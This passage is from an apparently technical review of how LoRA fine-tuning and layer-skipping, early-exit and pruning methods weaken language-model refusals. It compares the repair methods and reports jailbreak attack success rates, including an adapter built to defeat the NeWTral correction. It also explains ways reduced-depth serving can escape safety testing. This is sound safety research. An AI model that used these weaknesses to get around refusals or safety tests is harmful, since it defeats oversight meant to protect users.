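RESTA, which Bhardwaj, Do and Poria proposed in 2024, adds a safety vector to the damaged model's weights. This vector is a difference in weights meant to represent safe behaviour, and it is multiplied by a chosen scale before it is added. If the safety vector in the example were (1, 0) and the scale 0.5, the update (0.3, 0.4) would become (0.8, 0.4). The method doesn't remove the harmful part of an update and relies on the addition to outweigh it.

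Marchenko Breneur and colleagues compared all of these methods on adapters trained with 5% harmful examples. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench requests that the model didn't refuse and its average score on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit constraints such as a word limit.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: not refused | Llama-3.2-3B: IFEval | Gemma-3-4B: not refused | Gemma-3-4B: IFEval |
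|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 2.7 | 73.6 | 2.5 | 76.5 |
| Unprotected adapter | 60.6 | 83.0 | 48.9 | 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1 | 80.9 | 4.0 | 85.1 |
| SaLoRA | 40.6 | 81.6 | 54.6 | 85.0 |
| RESTA | 5.2 | 66.5 | 6.5 | 63.6 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7 | 79.2 | 1.4 | 85.8 |

With the same threshold of 0.5, Safe LoRA worked on Gemma and failed completely on Llama, which supports Li, Si and colleagues' complaint that the method is unstable and depends on its settings. SaLoRA helped on Llama but not on Gemma. RESTA restored refusals on both models but lowered their IFEval scores below those without any adapter. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tried RESTA at only one scale, and a smaller one might have lowered IFEval less.

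CSULoRA scored best on safety by a wide margin. It lowered the IFEval score by 3.8 points on Llama but did not lower it on Gemma. It also appeared safer than the original models, but the difference was five or six requests out of 520, which could be chance. The refusal detector accepts statements such as "this request is illegal", so it could count an answer that gives a warning and then helps as a refusal. Each adapter also comes from only one training run.

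### Neural weight translation

Arazzi and colleagues replaced the fixed formula with a neural network that reads an adapter's weights and produces corrected ones. They call the method neural weight translation, or NeWTral. Someone has to train the network once for each backbone, after which an operator can apply it to new adapters:

1. The network's developer trains pairs of adapters on the same domain data, one of each pair with safety examples mixed in.
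2. Two networks learn to turn the unsafe adapter's weights into those of its safe partner. One makes small changes and the other makes large ones. They process A and B separately, with a separate sub-network for each matrix shape.
3. A small router learns to choose between them. From each matrix's position in the model and simple statistics, such as the mean and variance of its entries, it computes a number g between 0 and 1.
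4. The operator runs a finished adapter through the system, which mixes the two outputs for each matrix: corrected matrix = (1 − g) × small change + g × large change.

The operator needs no domain data or safety data, and the corrected adapter runs as fast as the old one. Across seven models, the method reduced average attack success from about 70% to 13%. Accuracy on domain questions fell by 3.7 points, compared with 2.8 points when the training data included safety examples from the start. The correction also carried over to domains that the network wasn't trained on, where the share of answers Llama Guard rated unsafe was 0.7 to 6.7 points higher than when the domain was included.

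Results were weaker on 14 public adapters from Hugging Face, where the share of coherent, harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve improved, while the other two had many matrices that the network couldn't process.

Since the backbones had no refusal training, these experiments don't show that NeWTral can repair a safety-tuned model that an adapter has damaged. NeWTral also does not protect against a publisher who designs an adapter to defeat it. Arazzi and colleagues built such an adapter, and after correction it answered 85.0% of harmful questions, compared with 2.5% for the same adapter without the sabotage.

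### Tests by other researchers

In each of these papers, the proposed method performs best or close to it. This need not be bias, since developers publish methods that succeed in their own set-up, but the set-ups differ a great deal. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that the Safe LoRA and SaLoRA experiments adapted different layers and used different ranks, learning rates, training lengths, harmful questions and judges. Because Llama Guard often labels incoherent text unsafe, a correction that damages a model's fluency could look less safe than it is.

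The methods did much worse when Arazzi and colleagues tested them on domain adapters for an instruction-tuned backbone. Attack success was 54.1% without any correction, 54.5% with SaLoRA and 43.6% with CSULoRA, compared with 1.7% for CSULoRA in its developers' test. Harder questions and a different measure probably explain part of the gap. The rate for the backbone with no adapter is missing, so we can't tell how much of the damage CSULoRA repaired. It repaired nearly all of it if that rate is near 40%, but very little if the rate is near zero.

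*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested SaLoRA in an experiment that proposed no competing method. After training on harmless data, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model refused 99% of requests with SaLoRA, compared with 95% with an ordinary adapter and 82% before training. The ordinary adapter had not reduced refusals, so there was no damage for SaLoRA to prevent, although the paper takes the result as support for SaLoRA. When 5% of the training data was harmful, attacks succeeded 94% to 96% of the time with ordinary adapters, compared with 84% with SaLoRA on Llama and 88% with SaLoRA on Qwen. This small reduction is consistent with the CSULoRA comparison and suggests that SaLoRA offers little protection when the training data contains harmful examples.

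### Over-refusal

The experiments on Safe LoRA, SaLoRA and CSULoRA measured task performance but not refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so it is unclear whether the methods preserve the refusal gap. The rise from 82% to 99% with SaLoRA could be a real gain, or it could partly reflect a general reluctance to answer.

Without the router, NeWTral's large-change network lowered accuracy on harmless domain questions by 23.0 points on average and by 43.3 on Mistral. Arazzi and colleagues attribute this to over-refusal. With the router, accuracy on harmless questions was the same for corrected and uncorrected adapters, about 80%.

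Good task scores don't rule out over-refusal either, because few ordinary task questions sound dangerous enough to reveal it. *HyperSafe* (2026), for example, kept task accuracy within one point while reducing harmful answers from 19–31% with ordinary adapters to below 1%. It restores safety while the model runs, using an extra network 3% to 4% the size of the backbone.

### Whether safety lies in the weight difference

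Safe LoRA and CSULoRA both assume that the difference between aligned and unaligned weights captures what keeps a model safe. But this difference also contains everything else the model learned after pretraining, including how to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this, and tested whether it matters by replacing the pretrained weights with those of a chat model whose refusals they had removed by training on harmful examples. The difference should then consist mostly of safety. Safe LoRA performed almost identically with either version, but this test used an adapter trained only on harmful data, where removing nearly the whole update would work whatever difference was used.

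A more basic objection is that V spans directions but doesn't say which way along them is safe. Consider an update equal to −V. Adding it to the aligned weights gives back the unaligned model:

W_aligned − V = W_unaligned

An update equal to −V lies entirely within the directions that V spans, so an exact projection would leave it unchanged. A low-rank adapter can't copy all of −V, but it could copy the strongest directions, and CSULoRA would keep those in full. CSULoRA's good results on adapters trained with harmful examples suggest that those adapters' harmful updates lay mostly outside these directions, but the method doesn't guarantee that this will be true of other adapters.

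SaLoRA follows the opposite rule to Safe LoRA. It removes the part of an update that lies along its safety directions and keeps the rest. If the first axis in the example were such a direction, SaLoRA would turn (0.3, 0.4) into (0, 0.4), whereas Safe LoRA's projection gives (0.3, 0). The two rules don't strictly contradict each other, because "the safety subspace" means different things in the two papers. SaLoRA finds its directions in the model's outputs on harmful prompts, while Safe LoRA finds them in the weights.

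Arazzi and colleagues argue that no single set of directions can work for every adapter. In each of eight domains, they subtracted the weights of the ordinary adapter from those of its safety-trained partner. The average cosine between these differences across domains was 0.028, so the change that made a medical adapter safe was almost unrelated to the change that made a legal one safe. Ordinary differences between training runs may account for much of this. The two adapters in each pair had a cosine of only 0.207, and if they were the same size, the difference between them was about 1.26 times as large as either adapter. A small shared safety component could easily be lost in a difference that large. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge a broader doubt, citing Shah and colleagues (2025), who question whether safety can be separated from other behaviour in this way.

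Many users can't apply these corrections. Li, Si and colleagues note that Safe LoRA can't run if the developer hasn't released the pretrained version of a chat model, and the same is true of CSULoRA. Customers who tune a closed model through its developer's service have neither version. Users who have only the chat weights could train an unaligned copy on harmful examples, as Hsu and colleagues did, but that means building an unsafe model to repair another one. SaLoRA doesn't need the pretrained weights, but it requires control over the adapter's training. NeWTral needs a correction network already trained for the same backbone.

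## Ways of running fewer layers

Dynamic depth methods vary the number of layers a model uses at run time. They differ in how the layers are chosen and how often. If an operator fixes the depth for a whole deployment, safety testers can run the same configuration. If a trained component chooses the layers for every token, a safety test covers only the paths that its prompts trigger. The same limitation applies to routed adapters.

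### Early exit

The simplest early exit applies the model's usual final step to the state at an intermediate layer. This works badly on ordinary models. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) stopped Llama 2 7B after 16 of its 32 layers, and the model's score on a set of factual questions fell from 25.1% to below 0.1%. But many tokens don't need every layer. On one coding prompt, an older Llama model needed 23.45 of its 32 layers per token on average, so a perfect exit rule would have saved about a quarter of the computation.

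Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (CALM), let the model stop at a different layer for each token. After every layer, the method computes a confidence score and skips the remaining layers if the score passes a threshold. They tried three scores: the gap in probability between the two most likely next tokens, the similarity between the states before and after the layer, and the output of a small trained classifier. They also trained the whole model to predict the next token from every layer.

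CALM comes with a statistical guarantee. The operator picks a tolerance δ and an error rate ε, then sets the threshold using a sample of prompts so that, with probability at least 1 − ε:

average difference between early-exit and full-depth answers ≤ δ

This guarantee is too weak to protect refusals. It holds only for prompts like those in the sample, so if the threshold was set on news articles, the guarantee does not cover harmful requests. It also limits only the average difference, so if the difference runs from 0 to 1 and δ is 0.05, one answer in twenty could be completely different.

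LayerSkip uses the same exit layer for every token, and the operator chooses it. Elhoushi and colleagues retrained the whole model, dropping layers at random (later ones more often) and training the final step to work from any layer's output. This raised Llama 2 7B's score on the factual questions to 4.1% when it exited halfway through, compared with 23.2% for the retrained model at full depth. Retraining also changed the full-depth model, lowering Llama 3 8B's MMLU score from 66.5% to 60.5%, so refusal tests from before the retraining may no longer apply either.

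Jamialahmadi, Kavehzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Balcony*, avoid this by freezing the backbone and adding one new transformer layer at each exit. They train each new layer to reproduce the full model's next-token probabilities. When all its layers run, the model is identical to the original. At the exit that uses about half of LLaMA3-8B's weights, the average score on five tasks fell from 74.3% to 63.2%. The training text was a general corpus, so an exit learns to refuse only to the extent that refusal carries over from imitating the full model on ordinary text.

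### Routers that skip layers

Glavas, Chataoui and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers*, found that pretrained models tolerate layer skipping much better than early exit.

In *Mixture-of-Depths*, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024) trained models with routers from the start. At each routed layer, the router gives every token a weight r, and only the k tokens with the highest weights go through:

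selected token: new state = old state + r × (what the layer computes)

other tokens: new state = old state

The developer fixes k, the number of tokens a skippable layer processes, before training. In the best variant, every second layer processed only 12.5% of the tokens. Picking the top k requires comparing each token with later ones, which don't exist yet during generation, so the model has to predict whether each token would have been in the top k.

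FlexiDepth, DiffSkip and Router-Tuning add routers to models that are already trained. According to Li and Harris, DiffSkip skips feed-forward networks, Router-Tuning has separate versions for whole layers, attention and feed-forward networks, and FlexiDepth skips whole layers, but only in the second half of Llama-3-8B. FlexiDepth therefore always runs layers 6–12, which Li and colleagues linked to refusals in this model, but Li and Harris found more unsafe answers with it.

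Other methods fix the set of layers once per request. The router in *FiRST* (2024) picks a set of layers for the whole input, and every generated token uses that set. *LayerRoute* (2026) also sets one on-off gate per layer for each input, and it trains low-rank adapters alongside the gates. It therefore both skips layers and adds adapters, and either change can affect refusals. The routers in *Dr.LLM* (2025) can skip a layer, run it, or run it twice.

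With *AVERT* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the operator gives each request a budget, such as 60% of the layers on average, and routers divide it among the tokens. In one response at 60%, tokens used from 2 to 31 of the 32 layers. A token may also run a layer at a low budget but skip it at a higher one. A model that refuses a harmful request at 60% could therefore comply at 80%, so each budget needs its own test.

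How much of the model runs for one user can depend on other users' requests. GateSkip, a method that Zheng and colleagues compare with theirs, ranks all the tokens in a batch together and runs each part of a layer only for the higher-ranked ones. At a nominal budget of 40%, it ran 100% of the computation with one request in the batch, 63% with two, and about 30% with eight or sixteen. A safety test that sent one prompt at a time would therefore measure the model at full depth, while users of a busy server would get only about 30% of the computation.

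### Recurrent-depth models and depth pruning

A recurrent-depth model applies the same block of layers repeatedly. Azizi and colleagues write this as:

h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x)

Here x is the input, h_k is the internal state after k loops, and f is the shared block. A final step turns the last state into next-token probabilities. Ouro, released in two versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, repeats its whole stack of layers, and its developers trained it with four loops. Huginn-0125 repeats only a middle block, between a fixed entry section and a fixed exit section, and averaged 32 repetitions during training.

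The operator can set a lower number of loops, or let a small trained gate stop the model when further loops seem unlikely to help. In Ouro, both methods result in the same computation if they stop at the same loop. The model still uses every weight at least once, which makes the argument from unchanged weights especially tempting here.

Depth pruning, as in ShortGPT, offers no such choice at run time. The table compares the main methods.

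| Method | What sets the depth | How often it is set | What developers train |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | Confidence threshold | Every token | Whole model |
| LayerSkip (exit only) | Operator | Once per deployment | Whole model |
| Balcony | Operator, by load or device | Whenever the operator changes it | New exit layers |
| Mixture-of-Depths | Router with a fixed quota | Every token and routed layer | Whole model and routers |
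| FlexiDepth, DiffSkip, Router-Tuning | Router | Every token and routed layer | Small added components |
| AVERT | Router, guided by a request's budget | Every token and routed layer | Routers, replacement modules, adapters |
| Ouro, Huginn-0125 | Operator or exit gate | Each run, or during it | Whole model |
| ShortGPT | Developer or operator | Once, permanently | Nothing in its basic form |

### What happens to a token that skips a layer

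Suppose a token reaches layer 20 and the router skips it. With a plain skip, layer 21 receives exactly the state that layer 20 would have received. Layer 21 learned to work with layer 20's contribution, so several methods put a small module in its place:

state after layer 20 = state before layer 20 + output of the small module

Li and Harris first train this module to imitate the full layer's output. When they removed the modules from SafeDepth, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 66.64% to 4.02%.

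Skipping also affects later tokens. A token that skips a layer may leave no keys and values there, so later tokens that run the layer can't attend to it. SafeDepth computes and stores the keys and values even when it skips the rest of the layer. Without this step, its GSM8K accuracy was 0.83%.

When a token exits early, the layers above the exit compute no keys and values for later tokens to attend to. CALM fills this gap by copying the token's last state upwards and letting each higher layer compute its own keys and values from the copy. Schuster and colleagues tested this on an 8-layer model that wrote summaries, exiting as soon as a layer's prediction matched the full model's. The summaries scored 38.24 for overlap with reference texts, compared with 38.32 at full depth, although the model used only 1.53 layers per token. The score dropped to 23.02 when they instead copied the exit layer's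 keys and values, which are of little use to other layers because each layer has its own key and value weights.

AVERT stores no keys or values for a token at the layers it skips, but its quality doesn't collapse the way SafeDepth's did. One likely reason is that it learned to work without them. Another is that it runs the whole prompt at full depth, so none of the prompt's keys and values are missing. That could matter for refusals too, since the signals for harmfulness and refusal appear at the end of the prompt. If the last prompt tokens skipped a layer and stored nothing, the answer tokens couldn't read the signals at that layer.

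AVERT also runs the first two decoding steps in full. Since processing the prompt produces the first token of the answer, the first three tokens are all computed with every layer, and refusals depend heavily on those tokens. However, Zheng and colleagues train AVERT's adapters on Alpaca, the same data that weakened refusals in several chat models. Their main experiments measured answer quality and speed, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

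### Self-speculative decoding

Early exit can also speed up a model without changing its answers. In self-speculative decoding, early layers write a draft and the full model checks it. LayerSkip's version works as follows:

1. The model writes a few draft tokens, exiting early for each one.
2. The remaining layers process all the draft tokens together, which takes less time than generating them one by one. They reuse the keys and values that the early layers have already stored.
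3. The server compares each draft token with the full model's choice at that position.
4. It keeps the draft up to the first disagreement, adds the full model's own token there, and starts a new draft.

Elhoushi and colleagues measured speedups of 1.34 to 2.16 times. They always used greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most probable token. Each token is then the one the full model would pick given the tokens before it, so the answer, including any refusal, is what the full model would have written alone, apart from rare rounding differences.

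If the model samples its tokens at random, exact checking has to preserve their probabilities. Let p(x) be the full model's probability for token x and q(x) the draft's. The standard rule accepts a draft token with probability p(x)/q(x), or always if p(x) is larger. After a rejection, it draws a replacement in proportion to p(x) − q(x), using only tokens for which this is positive. The total probability of x is then:

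min(p(x), q(x)) + [p(x) − min(p(x), q(x))] = p(x)

The first term comes from accepted drafts and the second from replacements. Suppose the full model would open its answer to a harmful request with "I" (as in "I can't help") 90% of the time and with "Sure" 10% of the time. The early layers alone would draft "I" 40% of the time and "Sure" 60% of the time. The server accepts every drafted "I", which accounts for 40% of cases. It accepts a drafted "Sure" with probability 0.1/0.6, which accounts for another 10%. In the remaining 50%, it rejects "Sure" and replaces it with "I". The answer therefore opens with "I" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, as in the full model.

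Relaxed acceptance saves more time by keeping more draft tokens, but it breaks this guarantee. Suppose the server accepts any draft token to which the full model gives a probability of at least 5%. "Sure" now always passes, so it opens 60% of answers instead of 10%. The full model then continues from an opening it would rarely have generated, and answers that start with compliance tend to continue that way. Researchers don't seem to have compared refusals under exact and relaxed checking, so the size of this effect in real models is unknown.

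Even exact checking preserves only the behaviour of the model that does the checking. LayerSkip uses the retrained model for this, rather than the original that the developer tested. Checking with the unmodified original preserves the refusals that the developer tested.

### What skipping saves

Skipping 8 of 32 layers leaves 24, so each token needs 75% of the usual layer computation. If the answer also becomes a third longer, the saving disappears:

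0.75 × 4/3 = 1

Li and Harris measured both effects on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives the average answer length in tokens and the total computation per request, in trillions of operations, for GSM8K problems and for harmful requests from WildJailbreak.

| Method | GSM8K: tokens | GSM8K: computation | WildJailbreak: tokens | WildJailbreak: computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full depth | 167 | 3.70 | 123 | 3.97 |
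| FlexiDepth | 188 | 3.19 | 358 | 7.07 |
| DiffSkip | 512 | 6.78 | 1,022 | 14.05 |
| ShortGPT | 511 | 6.84 | 1,014 | 13.51 |

FlexiDepth used 14% less compute on the maths problems, even though its answers were 13% longer. On harmful requests, its answers were almost three times as long and took 78% more compute. This is probably partly because refusals are short, so a model that refuses less writes more. DiffSkip and ShortGPT saved no compute on either set, because over 90% of their answers repeated the same text until they reached the length limit.

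### Research methods and products

There is little public evidence about which of these methods commercial products use. Jamialahmadi and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, suggest that a cloud service could choose exits according to how many queries it receives per second, but they do not report that any service does this. Zheng and colleagues write that a service "may assign" different budgets to requests, and they timed their method on fixed test workloads on a single GPU.

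Recurrent-depth models are closer to ordinary use because, according to Azizi and colleagues, their developers have released them with adjustable computation as a main feature. Meta has also published LayerSkip's code and models. Anyone who hosts either kind of model can therefore vary its depth today. An operator of Ouro or Huginn-0125 can do so without changing the model's name or stored weights, so a user could not tell from either how many loops produced an answer.

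## What skipping layers does to refusals in ordinary transformers

Skipping layers can badly weaken a model's refusals while barely changing its maths scores. But in some experiments, models kept refusing after they could no longer solve school maths problems, and in one, an automated attack worked less well when the model stopped early. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the shortened models were trained and whether the harmful requests were plain or disguised. Some also comes from models that were too damaged to answer anything.

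### Routers that skip layers

Li and Harris compared several layer-skipping models with their originals. In the table, the GSM8K column gives the percentage of maths problems solved. The next three columns give the percentage of answers to harmful requests that WildGuard judged unsafe, and the last gives the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused. "HarmBench, disguised" means HarmBench requests placed inside human-written jailbreaks.

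| Model | GSM8K | HarmBench | HarmBench, disguised | WildJailbreak | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, full depth | 70.36 | 3.77 | 9.00 | 8.33 | 4.40 |
| FlexiDepth | 65.66 | 11.95 | 55.44 | 41.67 | 12.00 |
| DiffSkip | 63.28 | 11.95 | 45.56 | 31.25 | 12.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, full depth | 70.74 | 4.40 | 38.25 | 52.08 | 4.00 |
| Router-Tuning, whole layers | 72.02 | 81.13 | 63.94 | 72.92 | 1.60 |
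| Router-Tuning, attention | 41.17 | 34.59 | 42.88 | 67.71 | 1.60 |
| Router-Tuning, feed-forward | 73.46 | 42.14 | 51.50 | 69.79 | 10.80 |

FlexiDepth's maths score fell by less than 5 points, but it gave unsafe answers on WildJailbreak five times as often as the original model. The WildJailbreak percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 96 prompts, so unsafe answers rose from 8 to 40, far more than chance would produce. FlexiDepth and DiffSkip differ by only ten answers, which could be chance.

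Both Llama variants lost much more safety on disguised requests than on plain ones. On StrongREJECT, whose requests are plain, FlexiDepth's rate rose only from 0.32% to 1.60% (from one answer to five, out of 313). Both models refused more of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so they did not simply become more permissive. On the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, refusals fell from 21.88% at full depth to 5.47% for FlexiDepth and 7.81% for DiffSkip.

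Two of the three Router-Tuning models solved slightly more GSM8K maths problems than the original Qwen model, but their unsafe-response rates on plain HarmBench requests were 81.13% and 42.14%, up from 4.40%. An operator who checked only GSM8K would have concluded the change was harmless. Testing on more tasks would have given some reason for doubt, since the whole-layer version's MMLU score fell from 73.57% to 55.54%.

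It is doubtful that skipping caused these rises, however. On WildJailbreak, the feed-forward version's answers were as long as the original's (an average of 636 tokens, compared with 635), but it used slightly more computation (11.52 trillion operations, up from 11.32 trillion). By that measure it skipped little or nothing, so the training that came with the routers may have caused the rises instead. A further experiment on FlexiDepth tests the effect of skipping directly.

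### Skipping during prefill and during decoding

Li and Harris forced the trained FlexiDepth model to run every layer it would otherwise have skipped, either while it processed the prompt, while it generated the answer, or both. The table gives the percentage of responses that were unsafe, then the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

| Layers restored during | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | XSTest refusals |
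|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither phase | 41.67 | 11.9 | 1.6 | 12.0 |
| Prefill | 9.6 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 27.6 |
| Decoding | 36.4 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Both | 7.6 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 7.2 |

Restoring the layers during prefill removed most of the unsafe answers, while restoring them only during decoding made little difference. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the signals for harmfulness and refusal form at the end of the prompt. But running prefill at full depth and then skipping layers during the answer also made the model refuse 27.6% of harmless prompts, more than any other setting. AVERT processes the whole prompt at full depth and skips layers later, so its operators should especially check for over-refusal.

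Restoring every layer in both phases did not quite reproduce the original model's results, even though the backbone is frozen. The HarmBench rate was 5.0% rather than 3.77%, a difference of two answers, and XSTest refusals were 7.2% rather than 4.40%, a difference of seven. Li and Harris don't explain this. FlexiDepth may scale each layer's contribution by the router's score, as Mixture-of-Depths does. If so, forcing a layer to run would not restore its exact original contribution.

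Another problem with the WildJailbreak column is that its rates apparently don't all come from the same sample. The three restored rates correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 250, whereas 41.67% fits a sample of 96. The effect of restoring prefill is too large for a difference in samples to explain, but the smaller difference between 41.67% and 36.4% means little.

### Restoring one layer at a time

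Full restoration adds many layers at once, so it can't show whether the effect depends on the amount of added computation or its location. Li and Harris therefore restored one layer at a time, from 17 to 32, and left the router's other choices alone, so each test added the same amount of computation. Before any restoration, 50.0% of answers were unsafe. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 during prefill cut the rate to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 gave 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 changed nothing. Restoring some layers made the model less safe. Restoring layer 18 only during decoding had no effect.

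The starting rate of 50.0% doesn't match the 41.67% in the earlier tests. Every rate quoted here corresponds to a whole number of unsafe answers out of 32 (16, 7, 15 and 16), so a smaller sample would explain the mismatch. With so few prompts, the improvement from layers 18 and 20 is probably real but exaggerated, because these were the best results among sixteen layers. But a drop from 16 unsafe answers to 7 in one place and no drop in another is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety depends only on how many layers run.

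### Requests that the model recognised but answered

FlexiDepth always runs layers 1 to 16, so while it reads a prompt, its internal state after layer 16 is identical to the original model's. Skipping can't have damaged any signal there. Li and Harris found a harmfulness signal in that state. A probe on the state at the last token of the input separated harmful from harmless prompts with an area under the ROC curve of 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of 200 harmful prompts, the model answered 62 harmfully even though the probe at layer 20 classified them as harmful.

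Skipping a single later layer occasionally turned a refusal into a harmful answer. This happened in six of the 176 refusals that Li and Harris tested this way. For example, the model refused a request for a fake news report about a government disaster, but wrote the report when layer 21 was skipped.

The paper reports only one change in the other direction, a harmful answer that became a refusal when a skipped layer ran. This is surprising because restoring layer 18 made at least nine answers safe in the previous experiment. Here an answer counted only if two judges agreed, and the prompts may have differed, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two results.

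The researchers also copied the state for a harmful request into a harmless one. The harmless prompt asked for a tutorial on repairing login vulnerabilities, and the harmful one asked how to exploit them. When they replaced the state of the last input token at layer 16, the model opened with "I am not capable of providing tutorials" but then explained how to repair the vulnerabilities. A random replacement of the same size didn't produce the refusal. This is one pair of prompts, but it agrees with other evidence that refusing a request and understanding it are partly separate.

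These experiments also help explain why FlexiDepth is less safe even though it never skips layers 6 to 12, the "safety layers" of this model. Harmful and harmless prompts may begin to separate in those layers, but the model still needs later layers to turn that difference into a refusal.

### An attack on early exits

Results from early exits point the other way. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) added Balcony exits to Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, then ran an established automated jailbreak attack at each exit. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, on 50 requests from each set.

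| Exit | Llama 3: HarmBench | Llama 3: AdvBench | Llama 2: HarmBench | Llama 2: AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 15 | 4 | 2 | 36 | 46 |
| Full depth (32 layers) | 28 | 28 | 44 | 54 |

On Llama 3, the attack succeeded 14 times on each set at full depth and only once or twice at the shallowest exit. The Llama 2 differences were four requests each, which could easily be chance. Najmuldeen and Mousavi describe shallow exits as "consistently more robust", but only the Llama 3 results strongly support this.

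It is also unclear whether these models refused harmful requests in the first place. The paper calls the backbone safety-aligned, but names only the pretrained LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, not the chat or instruct versions that Meta trained to refuse. It also doesn't report how the exits respond to plain harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that the untuned Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of plain harmful instructions, a higher rate than the attack achieved here at full depth. The prompts and judges differ, but the comparison shows that an attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the rate when there is no attack.

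A low attack success rate may only mean that an exit can't write a useful answer. At layer 15, Llama 3 scored 31.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, compared with 62.1% at full depth. This explanation is weaker at layer 18, where the model scored 61.4% on MMLU but the attack still succeeded on only 12% of HarmBench requests and none from AdvBench. However, choosing among four options is easier than writing instructions, and on a test of choosing sensible continuations the same exit scored 58.1%, compared with 79.2% at full depth. The researchers also stopped the attack after 150 optimisation steps at every exit. It had made less progress at the shallow exits, so more steps might have reduced some of the difference in success rates.

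### Removing layers and putting nothing in their place

Routers and Balcony exits come with trained parts that make up for missing layers. Azizi and colleagues removed layers from two ordinary 28-layer models without adding anything, as a control for their experiments on recurrent-depth models. They apparently removed layers from the end, since the control imitates stopping early. "Coherent" is the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that passed a check for broken text, and the two safety measures count only coherent answers.

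| Model | Layers run | Coherent (%) | GSM8K (%) | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 99.6 | 73.3 | 0.750 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27 | 98.1 | 63.3 | 0.731 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26 | 35.0 | 45.8 | 0.670 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24 | 14.2 | 5.8 | 0.443 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 28 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 0.540 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27 | 72.3 | 34.2 | 0.437 | 0.5 |

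Qwen3-1.7B kept 62.5% of its maths score and 89.4% of its refusal gap with two layers removed, while Qwen2.5-1.5B kept about 51% and 81% with one removed. In both models, the difference between the two percentages is unlikely to be due to chance. Harmful compliance rose to 27.0% among coherent answers, but there were only 37 of these. Among all answers, it was 10.0%, compared with 8.8% at full depth.

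Azizi and colleagues conclude that in ordinary models refusal is "the last thing to go". That holds against maths, but a study with more tasks suggests a narrower conclusion. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, pruned four small models by deleting the layers whose output differed least from their input. They measured safety with a balanced score on XSTest, which converts directly into the refusal gap:

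balanced score = (refusal rate on unsafe prompts + 1 − refusal rate on harmless prompts) / 2 = (1 + refusal gap) / 2

The table applies this conversion to their rounded scores. The last three columns show what percentage of the unpruned model's refusal gap, instruction-following score and maths score remained after pruning.

| Model | Layers removed | Gap before | Gap after | Gap kept | Instructions kept | Maths kept |
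|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 39 | 43 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 37 | 20 | 0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 29 | 33 | 6 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 64 | 66 | 2 |

In all four models, pruning reduced refusals less than maths ability, but in three of them refusals fell about as much as the ability to follow instructions. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards. Dhoka and colleagues detected refusals by matching phrases and didn't judge whether the other answers were harmful. Many of those answers were probably useless, since the pruned Llama model produced readable structured data for only 10% of the prompts that asked for it.

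Deleting individual weights can have the opposite effect to deleting layers. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) found in *Pruning for Protection* that removing up to 20% of Llama 2 Chat's attention weights made it refuse more jailbreaks, but removing 30% reversed the benefit.

### Broken text and harmful text

Li and Harris tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct pruned with ShortGPT, which removed 8 of its 32 layers. WildGuard, a safety judge, classified 73.16% of its answers to StrongREJECT as unsafe, compared with 0.32% for the original model. Taken at face value, that is one of the largest losses of safety in the study, but the score may not be reliable because the pruned model was broken. It solved only 2.05% of GSM8K problems and none of the programming problems, and 97.92% of its answers on WildJailbreak fell into repetition.

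WildGuard also counted 76.80% of the model's answers to harmless XSTest prompts as refusals. A model that really refused three quarters of harmless questions would be unlikely to help with three quarters of harmful ones, so the labels more likely reflect how WildGuard classifies garbled text. Scoring can also err in the other direction. When Azizi and colleagues ran Qwen3-1.7B at a quarter of its depth, their scoring counted 95.3% of its answers to harmful prompts and 99.4% of its answers to harmless ones as refusals, though the model solved no maths problems.

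They try to remove such answers before scoring. An answer passes if at most 25% of its three-word sequences repeat earlier ones and at most 2% of its neighbouring word pairs are the same word twice, as in "card card". They chose these limits using full-depth answers, of which at least 92% pass. The check uses only word counts, so it doesn't depend on the judge.

Dropping every answer that repeats itself could also discard real harm, because an answer may be useful before the repetition starts. DiffSkip fell into repetition in 94.92% of its GSM8K answers yet solved 63.28% of the problems, so it must usually have given the solution before repeating itself. It could do the same with harmful instructions. Cutting each answer where the repetition begins and judging only the text before that point would avoid this problem. DiffSkip's GSM8K score suggests that much of the text behind its 31.25%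 on WildJailbreak was usable, but nobody has checked how much.

### Why the experiments disagree

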